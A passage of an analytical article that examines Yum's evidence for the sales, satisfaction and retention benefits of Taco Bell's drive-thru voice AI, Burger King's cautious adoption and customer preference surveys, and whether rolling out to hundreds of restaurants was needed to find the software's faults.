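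### What supports the 2026 results?

Yum now links voice AI to a 1.5% rise in sales, a 6% rise in drive-thru satisfaction and better employee retention, as Small reported in November 2026. All three claims need a comparison, but only the retention claim includes one.

The extra sales come from larger orders, which is plausible because software can offer a side or a drink every time, even during a rush. Kell reports that Yum's touchscreen kiosks also consistently produce larger orders than cashiers do. But it is unclear whether Yum compared the restaurants with their own earlier sales or with other restaurants.

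Comparing restaurants that use voice AI only with their own past sales would be unreliable in 2026. Taco Bell's same-store sales rose 8% in the first quarter (Small, 2026, *Taco Bell Brings the Heat With 8% Same-Store Sales Growth*). In the third quarter, US same-store sales fell 4% as an outbreak of foodborne illness kept customers away (UA.News, *Yum Brands beats forecasts, Taco Bell sales fall 4%*). Swings of that size could easily hide a 1.5% effect or create a false one. A comparison with restaurants without voice AI over the same weeks would remove most of this problem, provided the outbreak hit both groups equally.

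Even then, owners who adopt new technology early may run better restaurants. Yum could account for this by comparing how sales changed in both groups after one of them got voice AI, or by adding it to the next 600 restaurants in random order.

Whether the 1.5% sales lift is real matters to franchisees. Taco Bell had about $15 billion in sales from 7,400 restaurants in 2024, or roughly $2 million each, so a lift of that size is worth about $30,000 a year per restaurant. If two-thirds of that remains after food and other costs, the franchisee gains $20,000. Presto's forecasts implied a yearly fee of about the same amount. Taco Bell's fee isn't public, but if it is similar, a franchisee who saves no labor would need the full lift to break even. Dausch told Kell that franchisees resist technology when Yum can't prove that it pays for itself.

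Lost customers could also cancel the gain. If the 1.5% is only an increase in average order size, a restaurant that loses 1.5% of its customers ends up with about the same sales as before.

The 6% rise in satisfaction has no stated starting point, and it isn't clear who answered the questions, though drivers who left without ordering probably didn't. The mystery-shopping results also showed that customers can be satisfied even when many orders are wrong, so this figure doesn't show whether the software was ready.

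According to Revell, Taco Bell compared retention at restaurants that use voice AI with retention at those that don't. It doesn't appear to have published the size of the difference. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) describes the supplier's evidence as "early signs" of lower turnover, which is more cautious than Yum's account.

A shortage of data can't explain the missing number. In August 2026, 3.5% of workers in hotels, restaurants and similar businesses quit. At that rate, if 900 restaurants employ 25 people each, nearly 800 workers would leave every month. If the system reduced departures by 10%, about 80 fewer would leave, a difference that should be distinguishable from chance within a few months. The harder problem is again that better-run restaurants may have adopted the system first, and they would keep their employees longer with or without it.

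### Burger King and customers who refuse

Burger King has tested voice AI for several years with partners including Google. In September 2026 it had the software in 50 to 70 restaurants, according to Entrepreneur, so it has hardly expanded. Early that year the company considered wide use too risky, according to HWSW's *AI-jal figyelné az amerikai Burger King, hogy udvarias-e a kiszolgálás*, a Hungarian article based on an interview with Burger King's digital chief.

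Burger King is much bolder with AI that talks to its employees than with AI that takes customers' orders. It planned to bring BK Assistant, the platform behind its headset assistant Patty, to every US restaurant by the end of 2026, Verdict Foodservice reported. If Patty tells an employee the wrong number of bacon slices for a burger, the employee may notice before a customer gets the food, whereas mistakes by ordering software reach the customer directly.

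Burger King's known problem is that some drivers leave because they don't want to talk to a bot. Better speech recognition won't win these customers back, and their leaving doesn't show that anyone reduced supervision. A worker on a headset might save some of the orders by speaking up as soon as a driver hesitates. The company is instead building a way for customers to choose a person. It hasn't published how many drivers leave, how many left when employees took orders, or how closely crews listen.

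Surveys suggest that many customers would like this choice. Technomic, a restaurant research firm, found that 23% of consumers consider AI ordering at the drive-thru appealing and 46% consider it a turnoff. *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) describes research by the advisory firm Metrigy, which found that about 80% of consumers prefer human order takers to AI agents. Metrigy also found that about 22% prefer AI, while businesses believe the share is around 40%. Preference for AI did grow by more than four percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026.

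Surveys about customer service in general give similar results. The Swedish article *Snabbmatskedjorna satsar allt på AI, kunderna vill fortfarande ha en människa*, from Dagens PS, cites a British survey in which 83% preferred a real person and 4% a chatbot, though about a third would choose AI if it meant lower prices.

These survey answers probably overstate how many drivers leave a drive-thru. Nobody has reported anything close to 46% leaving, and most customers in Google's field study liked the system once they had used it. People who say in a survey that they prefer a human may not care enough to look for another restaurant.

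Burger King's new option could properly measure how many customers prefer a person, because they will have to ask for one. If half of the 80% who say they prefer a person did so, workers would take 40% of orders, and much of the expected labor saving would disappear. A chain should want to know how many customers will ask before it extends automated ordering to hundreds more restaurants.

### Did Taco Bell need hundreds of restaurants to find the faults?

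Critics of Taco Bell can point out that in August 2025, with its ordering software in more than 500 restaurants, it was still discussing with franchisees whether people take orders better during a rush. A year earlier, the software was in more than 100 restaurants, which was enough to find out. Taco Bell could have switched it off during randomly chosen lunch hours and compared the results. Developers could have found the missing quantity limit in a laboratory.

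Crews bore much of the burden. If a restaurant takes 300 orders a day and employees step in on 30% of them, that is 90 interventions a day, or 36,000 across 400 additional restaurants. The real number was probably lower, because the mystery shoppers' orders were harder than average, but this was still a lot of work to add while the company was deciding when to use the software.

There is also a good argument for wide use, which can reveal faults that a small trial misses. Kempczinski called going from 10 restaurants to 14,000 "a big leap", with endless combinations of promotions, menus, dialects and weather. Taco Bell expanded from 13 states to 38, according to Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI*, and must have encountered accents and local menus that its first restaurants lacked. If a fault exists in only 1% of restaurants, there is a 37% chance that a random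 group of 100 will include none of them. For a group of 500, the chance is below 1%.

Justin Foster, a co-founder of the voice AI company Incept AI, told Food On Demand that the technology improves with more data and that Taco Bell was right to keep going. He has an interest in saying so, but he also contradicted a common sales claim, warning that restaurants hoping to pull people off the floor "really can't do it." His advice therefore supports expanding the technology to more restaurants without reducing their staff.

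McDonald's experience also gives the argument some support. It kept its test to about 100 restaurants and, as far as outsiders can tell, never reached its accuracy target. A small trial limits the harm from a fault but doesn't fix the fault. The comparison is weak, though, because McDonald's used an older system from a different supplier.

The need for data doesn't justify expanding at just any speed. A hundred restaurants with 300 orders a day produce almost 11 million orders a year, more than enough to find common mistakes. More restaurants mainly add variety, which Taco Bell could have gained from fewer restaurants spread across many regions. Neither fault in the famous videos depended on location.

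The best evidence in Taco Bell's favor is that in January 2025, during the rollout, mystery shoppers at Taco Bell got the right food at least as often as those on the comparison visits. The software often needed help, and the crews apparently gave it. Taco Bell expanded before its software could work alone and before the company had decided when to use it, but customers at the supervised restaurants don't seem to have received more wrong orders as a result.

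The accuracy that shoppers found in 2025 depended on employees monitoring nearly every order. Taco Bell hasn't disclosed whether employees in its 900 restaurants still do this, or whether those in the next 600 will. If they have stopped, that accuracy is no longer a reason to think the expansion is safe.
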